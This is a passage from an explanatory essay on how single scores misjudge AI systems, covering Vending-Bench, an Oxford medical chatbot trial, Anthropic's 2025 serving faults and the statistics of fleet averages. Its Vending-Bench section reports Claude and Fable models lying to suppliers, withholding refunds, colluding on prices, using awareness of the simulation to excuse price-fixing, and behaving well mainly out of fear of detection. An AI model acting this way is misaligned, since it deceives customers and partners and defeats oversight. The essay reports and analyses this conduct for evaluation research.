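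If this is right, one training decision could have made the model both more honest and worse at business, without its honesty causing the low score. But the missing training may not fully explain the score, because Opus 4.8 also underperformed on Blueprint-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test of spatial reasoning that should require little commercial skill.

A more direct test would keep the model fixed and change only the rules. Andon Labs could run Opus 4.7 with its usual instructions, then again with an added ban on lying to suppliers and withholding refunds. If the model obeyed and its average balance hardly fell, honesty would cost this model little money. A large fall would mean that much of the original score came from lying and withholding refunds. Five runs under each set of rules might be too few to tell, since one large scam can greatly change an average.

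Opus 4.8 is a clearer case of deployment mismatch than the coding agents or the self-driving fleets, because its developer removed training for the kind of work the benchmark then tested. The case is still imperfect, since some of the loss came from a setting that Andon Labs could change, and no one has published a comparison of versions of the model that differ only in that training.

### The risk of training for profit

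Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.7 suggests that restoring the business training would be a limited remedy, because training for a metric can also teach a model forbidden ways to raise it.

Suppose that lying about a competing quote saves a model $1,000 over the year. Training that rewards only the final balance will reinforce the lie as well as good stock-keeping. The developer might respond with a $2,000 penalty whenever an automated checker catches the lie. But if the checker catches it only 30 per cent of the time, the average penalty is $600 and lying still gains the model $400. To remove the incentive, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is $1,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $3,333. For a subtler lie that saves the same amount but has a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $10,000. A penalty between those two amounts would discourage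 only the more obvious lie.

Fable 5's conduct might reflect an incentive of this kind. It lied in negotiations and colluded on prices, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's refusals depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not how much harm it would do. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation, and it has no direct evidence of what Fable 5's training rewarded.

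The evidence that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8 is also limited. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a difference at least this large would occur about 10 per cent of the time by chance. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. After Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

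Even Opus 4.8's better conduct may depend on whether it expects to be punished. When it declined to collude, its written reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment. In one case it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 often recognised the simulation, and could use this to excuse price-fixing or to guess which penalties the designers had programmed. If fear of punishment is what restrains it, it could behave worse in a job with weaker checks.

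A developer's general safety tests may not reveal the problem. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of how the model made false claims to suppliers and neglected refunds. Both results could be accurate, because a broad audit may include many situations where lying brings no advantage, while in Vending-Bench it often does. An operator who plans to judge a model by profit should give more weight to tests like Vending-Bench.

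The misconduct took place in a simulation, and a model that knows this might behave better with real customers. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies 79 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, a model that lied only when it thought it was in a simulation would probably still lie to some real customers.

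## Medical chatbots tested alone and used by the public

Vending-Bench's customers and suppliers are software, so it doesn't show how a model would do with real ones. In medicine, researchers have run the same cases with language models alone, with simulated patients and with real people. The models did very well alone, but people who used them were worse at working out what was wrong than people who didn't use them.

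### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Three doctors wrote descriptions of ten patients, whose conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They revised each description until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each description might indicate.

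Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK took part online. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant was given up to two scenarios, and for each one chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The study continued until every group had given 600 responses. The researchers counted an answer on conditions as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

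Random assignment makes this a cleaner comparison than the ones between coding agents or self-driving fleets, because every group received much the same mix of cases. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because a configuration fault had stopped GPT-4o and Llama 3 from replying to them.

They then gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

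| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers scored lower than any figure in the table. In every group that used a chatbot, fewer than 34.5 per cent of participants' answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 per cent gave the right level of care.

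Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, though the study's abstract describes their results on both conditions and level of care only as no better than the control group's. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a German news report, gives the control group's rate as 47 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly on level of care. Participants overall chose the correct level 43 per cent of the time and tended to underestimate the urgency of the case.

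Weak models explain part of the result on level of care. Even when given every fact, the three models chose correctly only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and Llama 3 on its own did not do significantly better than the people using it. But weak models can't explain much of the result on conditions, where the models averaged 94.9 per cent on their own. The scoring rule may explain some of that result, because it rewards long lists and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

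### Where the right answers were lost

In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time on average, roughly 26 percentage points less than when tested alone. The users' final answers named a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), a press release, calls this a "two-way communication breakdown".

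Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or of their own accord, but the other nine never did. In one conversation about gallstones, the user did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

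Two conversations with GPT-4o about the brain haemorrhage ended in opposite advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters news story, reports that GPT-4o correctly sent a user who described the "worst headache ever" to hospital, but told one with a "terrible" headache to lie down in a darkened room. Bean and colleagues note that only one of the two users said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a well-known warning sign of this kind of bleed. If that was the user sent to hospital, as seems likely, the model had responded to a relevant fact rather than a trivial change of wording, and its mistake was not asking the other user how the headache had started.

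The models also made errors that weren't caused by missing facts. Twice, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user provided more detail. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Some users coped with such errors. In a kidney-stone case, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms, and the user steered it back to the right conclusion.

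Many users then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if users had chosen among the suggestions at random. A participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 69 per cent of the time under the study's scoring, compared with 47 per cent for the control group. Most of the conditions on such a list would be wrong, but the chatbots often supplied a correct answer that their users didn't recognise. Two users judged the advice partly by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

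### Answering a case and taking a history

An exam question already includes the facts its writer considered important, but a patient may not know which facts matter, such as the timing of a headache. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's account and a usable description of the case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which means asking about the patient's symptoms and background. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

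Even when patients leave out few facts, a chatbot can often lack one it needs. Suppose a diagnosis depends on three facts and a patient volunteers each one 80 per cent of the time. If the omissions are independent, the chatbot receives all three in only 51 per cent of conversations. If it asks questions that recover half of the missing facts, it receives each fact 90 per cent of the time and all three 73 per cent of the time. More medical knowledge would change these numbers only by helping the chatbot choose its questions.

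*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the missing questions to how language models are trained. They first learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and then to give answers that people prefer and find helpful. The paper argues that the first kind of training teaches models to extend the text they are given but not to notice missing information. On this account, the model had the knowledge to ask but lacked "the objective to ask", which would be deployment mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but the Oxford study can't confirm it because it did not vary the models' training.

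*MentalHospital* (2026) gives some evidence that questioning and diagnosing are separate skills. It tested 12 language models, 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 to 2.54) but lower on professional interviewing (3.72 to 4.25). Interviewing was not the models' only weakness, as trainees also outscored the strongest specialised medical model on objective measures of clinical competence, by 27 percentage points on average.

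### Instructing a chatbot to interview

If chatbots fail because they don't ask questions, telling them to ask should help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 US users of the Fitbit health app completed a conversation with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The study randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot, which had different instructions.

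One version imitated an ordinary chatbot. It kept to health topics and listed possible diagnoses, but left the user to decide what to mention. Two others covered the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. One of these asked fixed questions, and the other could skip irrelevant ones. The last two chose their own questions over a set number of turns. The researchers compared each chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a health professional.

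All four interviewing versions did significantly better than the ordinary one, with accuracy averaging about 28 per cent higher. The versions that covered the standard topics included the reported diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.1 per cent for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chatbot apparently doesn't need a doctor's list of topics if it is told to find out more before it answers.

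The researchers improved the results with a prompt alone, which complicates the argument about training. Training may explain why a chatbot answers immediately by default, but an operator who keeps that default for medical use has also configured it badly.

The study only partly addresses the Oxford result. It scored the chatbot's list rather than what the user decided to do, so it covers the facts that users leave out but not the suggestions they ignore. It had no comparison group without AI. Only 1,228 participants, about 9 per cent, reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports may have been wrong. The researchers worked at Google and were testing the company's own model.

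Breda and colleagues found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, with odds of success about 2.6 times as high. However, the clinicians could not ask their own questions, and the rest of the study found that skill very valuable.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Developers' usual tests did not predict the Oxford result. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually met the approximate passing standard of 60 per cent. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores for identifying conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

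Across the medical cases, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. Had users done best on the cases with the highest exam scores, the exam could have been useful even if its scores were too high overall. Some of this may be noise, because the exam had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, and one answer out of six changes a score by 17 percentage points. Still, the exam lacked construct validity as a measure of how well the chatbots help the public.

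Simulated patients seem a better substitute, since they at least hold a conversation. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, for a total of 300 conversations. They gave it the scenario and told it to use lay language and not invent symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models and answered the same questions as the human participants.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time. The control group named a relevant condition 47 per cent of the time, and the real users did worse than that. Comparing only the simulated patients with the control group would have led to the mistaken conclusion that chatbots help people identify their condition.

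Simulated patients also poorly predicted which cases people would find hard. When GPT-4o's simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one case than another for level of care, its human users scored only about 3 points higher. The relationship was no stronger for the other two models, and there was none for naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas people's choices for the same case varied.

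Later studies suggest that this lack of variety is a general problem. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Across 17 models, the real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients, who on most questionnaires reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Larger models, added reasoning and different prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A chatbot tested on such patients would rarely be tested on someone with one severe symptom and few others.

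Simulated users are also too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators on non-medical tasks and found that the simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated agents' success rates. The simulators gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction.

This matters for training as well as testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants through simulated conversation generally have language models play the users, although other research has found that these models write in a predictable, cooperative and well-structured way. A chatbot trained with them to take medical histories might interview cooperative patients well but miss what vague or frightened patients leave out.

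### Objections and newer studies

The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research group on AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Real patients can answer questions that the written case doesn't cover, and they have more reason to persist. But the participants had the complete description in front of them and could have copied all of it into the chat, whereas a person in pain has to notice and remember the same facts. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger.

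The scenarios also involved common conditions, which may have helped the control group. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, included much less familiar diseases. Students with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of students with the model were correct and none of those without it were. The students' medical knowledge may have helped them judge the model's suggestions, or the diseases may have been so unfamiliar that any suggestion was useful. But medical knowledge does not guarantee a benefit, and Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even doctors with a language model did only marginally better than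 doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The Oxford study tested old models. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that it had phased out the tested model and that its current models are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data. Better medical knowledge could help a good deal with choosing the level of care, where the old models made many mistakes even when tested alone. It would help less with naming conditions, because a model that scores 95 per cent when given the full facts can gain at most 5 points. To improve users' results there, newer models would have to ask better questions or explain their suggestions better. They may do both, but a higher exam score would not show it.

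Some evidence suggests that newer models are still inconsistent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared models' triage advice with doctors', found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text changed in clinically irrelevant ways. They also recommended unnecessary care and failed to recommend care that was needed.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from offering 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Two chatbots followed a structured series of steps, and the third had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and rated safety similarly high in both kinds. People who used the structured chatbots more often felt prepared and confident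 about what to ask. Helping patients prepare for an appointment is less risky than helping them decide whether to make one, because a clinician will see them anyway. Feeling prepared also doesn't mean that users made better decisions.

Companies already offer chatbots for the riskier job of advising the public directly. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 to give people health guidance, including how urgently to see a clinician. Its errors may therefore reach patients without a clinician checking them first.

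No one appears to have repeated the full Oxford experiment with newer models. According to Newsmax, the Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time. The team could add a group whose chatbot must interview users before answering. If that group made better final decisions than the control group, it would show that interviewing still helps when users choose among the chatbot's suggestions themselves, which the Fitbit study could not test.

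## Claude requests sent to the wrong servers

The configuration fault in the Oxford study was easy to notice because two of the chatbots stopped replying. A fault is harder to find when the system still answers, but less well. Anthropic had this problem in August 2025, when its software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different kind of request. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how this fault and two others made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

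The mismatch here was between requests and server configuration, not between the model's training and its job. Users wanted the same work as before and judged it by the same standard. Anthropic only needed to send the requests to the right servers, so retraining the model or moving it to other work would have wasted effort.

### How short requests reached the long-context servers

Anthropic runs many copies of each model, and routing software decides which server handles each request. In August 2025, the company was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of 1 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). It had configured some servers for very long requests and others for ordinary ones, and the router was supposed to send each request to the right group.

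From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to the long-context servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why, or say how much worse they were. One possible reason is that some methods of extending a context window slightly reduce a model's quality on short texts.

On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share.

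The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups would probably go to the same server as the original request. Services often do this so that a server can reuse earlier work on a conversation, although Anthropic doesn't give its own reason. Sticky routing concentrates the worse answers among fewer people. Suppose 100 people each send 50 messages in a single conversation, and 1 per cent of the 5,000 messages go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server afresh for each message, about 40 people would get at least one worse answer, and most of those would get only one. If it kept each conversation on one server, one person would get 50 worse answers and the other 99 would get none.

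Even so, about 30 per cent of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of conversations because people start many conversations in a month. If 0.8 per cent of conversations are misrouted, someone who starts 45 conversations has a 30 per cent chance of having at least one misrouted. At 16 per cent, someone who starts two has about the same chance.

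On 9 September, Anthropic had said in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), only that the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true, but the share of users affected gives a better idea of why so many people complained. Anthropic also called the fault resolved, but according to the later postmortem, it deployed a fix on 4 September and did not finish rolling it out to its own platform until 16 September.

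The fault was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon and Google. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Even on Anthropic's own platform, many users saw normal performance while others got poor answers from the same model. These differences are good evidence that the model itself was sound, and none of the earlier cases offers such a direct comparison. However, all the figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in blaming its servers rather than its model.

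### Two more faults in the same weeks

Anthropic introduced two unrelated faults in late August, before it had found the first.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
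| Faulty choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August, reversed between 4 and 12 September | Inconsistent quality, even on the same prompt |

A Sonnet 4 user could have had all three problems in one week, while someone using Claude through Amazon or Google would not have had the second or third. People comparing experiences online would have described different symptoms on different dates, and Anthropic says the reports did not point to any single cause.

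The third fault was especially hard to reproduce. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and choosing among the likely ones. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, sometimes excluded the most probable token. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, including whether engineers had debugging tools on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

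Anthropic also disclosed the faults piecemeal. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that Anthropic had already reported problems that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours when it announced the Sonnet and Haiku faults on 9 September. It added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. A customer who checked the status log in early September could easily have concluded that a poor answer from Sonnet 4 was due to the model itself rather than a fault in how it was served.

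### Why the company's tests missed what users noticed

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the complaints grew more frequent. When they spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because the change seemed routine.

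Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Engineers also try it themselves and release it to a small group of users first. None of these checks revealed the decline, and Anthropic says this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. An agent that corrects an error in its code can still pass a benchmark that grades only the finished program. A user whose requests went to a misconfigured server would see more mistakes and have to wait for the corrections.

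The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. At first, more than 99 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, so an average over all of them would barely have moved. An evaluation can also only find a routing fault if its questions pass through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, and gives the load-balancing error as an example of what this should catch.

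Reading the bad conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can see them, particularly if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. The company plans to build tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. It has also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working set-up from a broken one, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

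Some users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately reducing quality to save money. Willison reads the company's statement that it never intentionally reduces quality because of demand as a direct reply to that accusation. The suspicion was understandable, since a cheaper model, a broken server and a bad answer produced by chance can all look the same to the user.

### The broken router at GPT-5's launch

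OpenAI had a related problem in the same month. Its *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit instruction, such as to think hard. Once users reach their usage limits, smaller versions of the two models handle their requests.

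On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman wrote that the router had been broken for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's router had presumably sent questions meant for the reasoning model to the fast model, whereas Anthropic's had sent requests to the right model on the wrong servers. The effect on a user's opinion would be similar, because both of OpenAI's models went by the name GPT-5. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

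He gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. He also said OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary", which determines when a question goes to the reasoning model. The router may therefore have been sending some questions to the wrong model even when it worked as designed.

The fault probably doesn't explain all of the disappointment with GPT-5. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) also blames the high expectations OpenAI's leaders had created. It adds that GPT-5 was at its best in coding, which produces fewer viral examples than a new image generator does.

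Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and stopped automatically passing their harder questions to a stronger model. Someone who judged OpenAI's best model by those answers would be making the same mistake as on launch day, although this time OpenAI had chosen the arrangement.

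### Claude Code's decline in 2026

Another episode occurred in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, so a customer testing the same model there would have found nothing wrong.

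The first change was a deliberate one by Anthropic, which lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. The company later made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic also says in this account that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is true only if lowering the default effort doesn't count as degrading them.

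Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. The second change, which Anthropic made on 26 March, was meant to save users money by clearing old reasoning once when they returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also prevented the software from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

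Human and automated reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. The staff took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Six days later, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

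Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline, much as the server faults had. This happened about six months after Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations. Those evaluations may have improved its server checks, but the new problems were in Claude Code itself. The company now plans to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, test every change to the instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually.

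### Configuration as an excuse

A developer can also find it convenient to blame a disappointing score on configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes replacing the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, with its own, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compact its context. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

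The Claude Code bug makes this more believable, because that model also did worse after losing its earlier reasoning. But OpenAI chose the settings after seeing the low score, and it produced the new result itself. The higher score is probably more relevant to a buyer whose software keeps the model's reasoning. The official score may still be better for comparing models, unless all their developers can choose their settings too.

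In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex Team (2025) investigated complaints that OpenAI's coding agent was getting worse. They found several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large issue that would explain a consistent decline. They linked some of the shifts to new features such as compaction, one of the two settings that OpenAI later credited with tripling its benchmark score.

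## What the cases share and why fleet averages hid the cause

In all six cases, people judged an AI system by one number or a general impression and concluded more than the evidence supported. The causes were different each time.

| Case | What the system was built for | What people judged it by | What the headline suggested | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Writing code, with training details unpublished | Share of pull requests merged | Devin and Copilot are weak | Devin is probably weaker than Codex, but Copilot's rank depends on which requests count |
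| Self-driving test fleets | Driving on public roads and, in Waymo's case, finding faults there | Miles per disengagement | Baidu is ahead of Waymo | Chance, easier routes and different counting rules could explain the order |
| Anthropic's office shop | Helping users | Profit | Claude can't run a shop | A mixture of unreliability, poor tools and perhaps too much helpfulness |
| Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2 | General work, without the business training Opus 4.7 had | Money after a simulated year | Opus 4.8 is worse than Opus 4.7 | Probably mismatch in part, along with a memory problem |
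| Medical chatbots | Answering general questions | Decisions of the people using them | Chatbots know too little medicine | Missing questions and overlooked suggestions, plus real weakness in judging urgency |
| Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | Ordinary requests on servers set up for them | Users' impressions | The model has got worse | Bad configuration |

Most of the headline numbers were correct. Baidu reported only six disengagements, and Opus 4.8 finished the simulated year with less money than Opus 4.7. The mistake was treating such numbers as measures of overall ability.

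### Similar scores, different causes

Standardising the coding agents' rates for task mix barely changed them, even though bug fixes make up about 40 per cent of Copilot's pull requests and 20 per cent of Codex's in the counts by Rahman and colleagues. An operator who sees unequal work should therefore calculate its effect before blaming it for a low score. Outsiders couldn't do that for the self-driving fleets, because the published totals did not separate easy roads from hard ones. Even on identical routes, Baidu's six disengagements would have been too few to rank it reliably ahead of Waymo.

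In Anthropic's office shop, generosity to customers lowered profit, while in the simulated shop, dishonesty could raise it without any penalty in the score. So we can't tell from profit alone whether a model that earned little was incompetent or scrupulous, or whether one that earned a lot was skilled or cheating. For Opus 4.8, the only way to find out was to read the transcripts.

Splitting up an average helps only if the groups differ in whatever went wrong. The medical exams didn't include a conversation with a patient, so breaking down their results by disease would not have exposed the chatbots' problem. When Claude's requests were misrouted, a breakdown by server could have shown the fault quickly, but one by type of task would probably have shown little.

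In only three of the cases (the coding agents, the cars and Claude's servers) did an average over several systems or servers hide the cause. In the others, a single score for one system hid it in much the same way.

### One bad assignment in a fleet of fifty

Suppose fifty systems each do 200 tasks a day and succeed on 80 per cent of them. The operator then gives one system work it was not trained for, and its success rate falls to 50 per cent. The fleet's average falls by 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 points, to 79.4 per cent.

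The average also varies from day to day by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a success rate p over n independent tasks, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The fleet does 10,000 tasks a day, so the standard error of its daily average is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 points. A fall of 0.6 points is only one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. After a fall of that size, an alarm set to trigger when the average is at least two standard errors below normal would do so on only about 31 per cent of days.

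If nothing else changed, four days of data would halve the standard error to 0.2 points, and a fall of 0.6 points would be hard to dismiss as chance. But work is harder on some days than others. If this typically moves the fleet's daily average by 1 point, the operator would need about a month of data to be equally confident.

The fall is much clearer in the system's own score. On 200 tasks the standard error is 2.8 points, so a 30-point fall is more than ten standard errors. The lowest of the other 49 systems would typically score about 74 per cent that day, so a ranking shows the problem at once, but it also makes the system look weak.

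Only results broken down by task type can show the reason. Suppose the system has 200 tasks, 100 of its usual kind and 100 of a new kind. Each row of this invented table has an overall score of 50 per cent.

| Explanation | Its success on usual tasks | Its success on new tasks | Other systems' success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Harder task mix | 80% | 20% | 20% |
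| Deployment mismatch | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Even this breakdown does not always identify the cause. If the system lacks a tool that only the new tasks require, its results will look like mismatch, although the cause is bad configuration. Mismatch can also make a system look weak overall, since a system judged on speed, which its training never rewarded, might fall short on every type of task.

A drop in one system's performance is even harder to see in the average when that system does little of the fleet's work. Claude Code wrote only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests in the coding dataset, so a 30-point fall in its merge rate would lower the combined rate for all five agents by about 0.4 points. Codex wrote 65 per cent of the pull requests, so the combined rate mostly reflects Codex. Anthropic at first misrouted about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. If success on those had fallen by 30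 points, the overall average would have fallen by 0.24 points. Users also couldn't rank the servers to find the bad ones, because every server answered under the same model name.

Averaging over task types can also hide where the choice of system matters. Pinna and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered for documentation, where every agent had more than 79 per cent of its requests merged, but mattered much more for bug fixes. A team that needs an agent only for documentation would learn little from the overall ranking.

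### Groups that nobody labelled

Results by task type can mislead if the labels are too broad, since one label can cover both easy and hard cases. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A dataset can contain groups of cases that have no label of their own, and a model may do much worse on some of these groups than its average suggests. They found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important groups.

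Their most worrying example was a model that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then measured the model's AUC separately for patients with and without a drain. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

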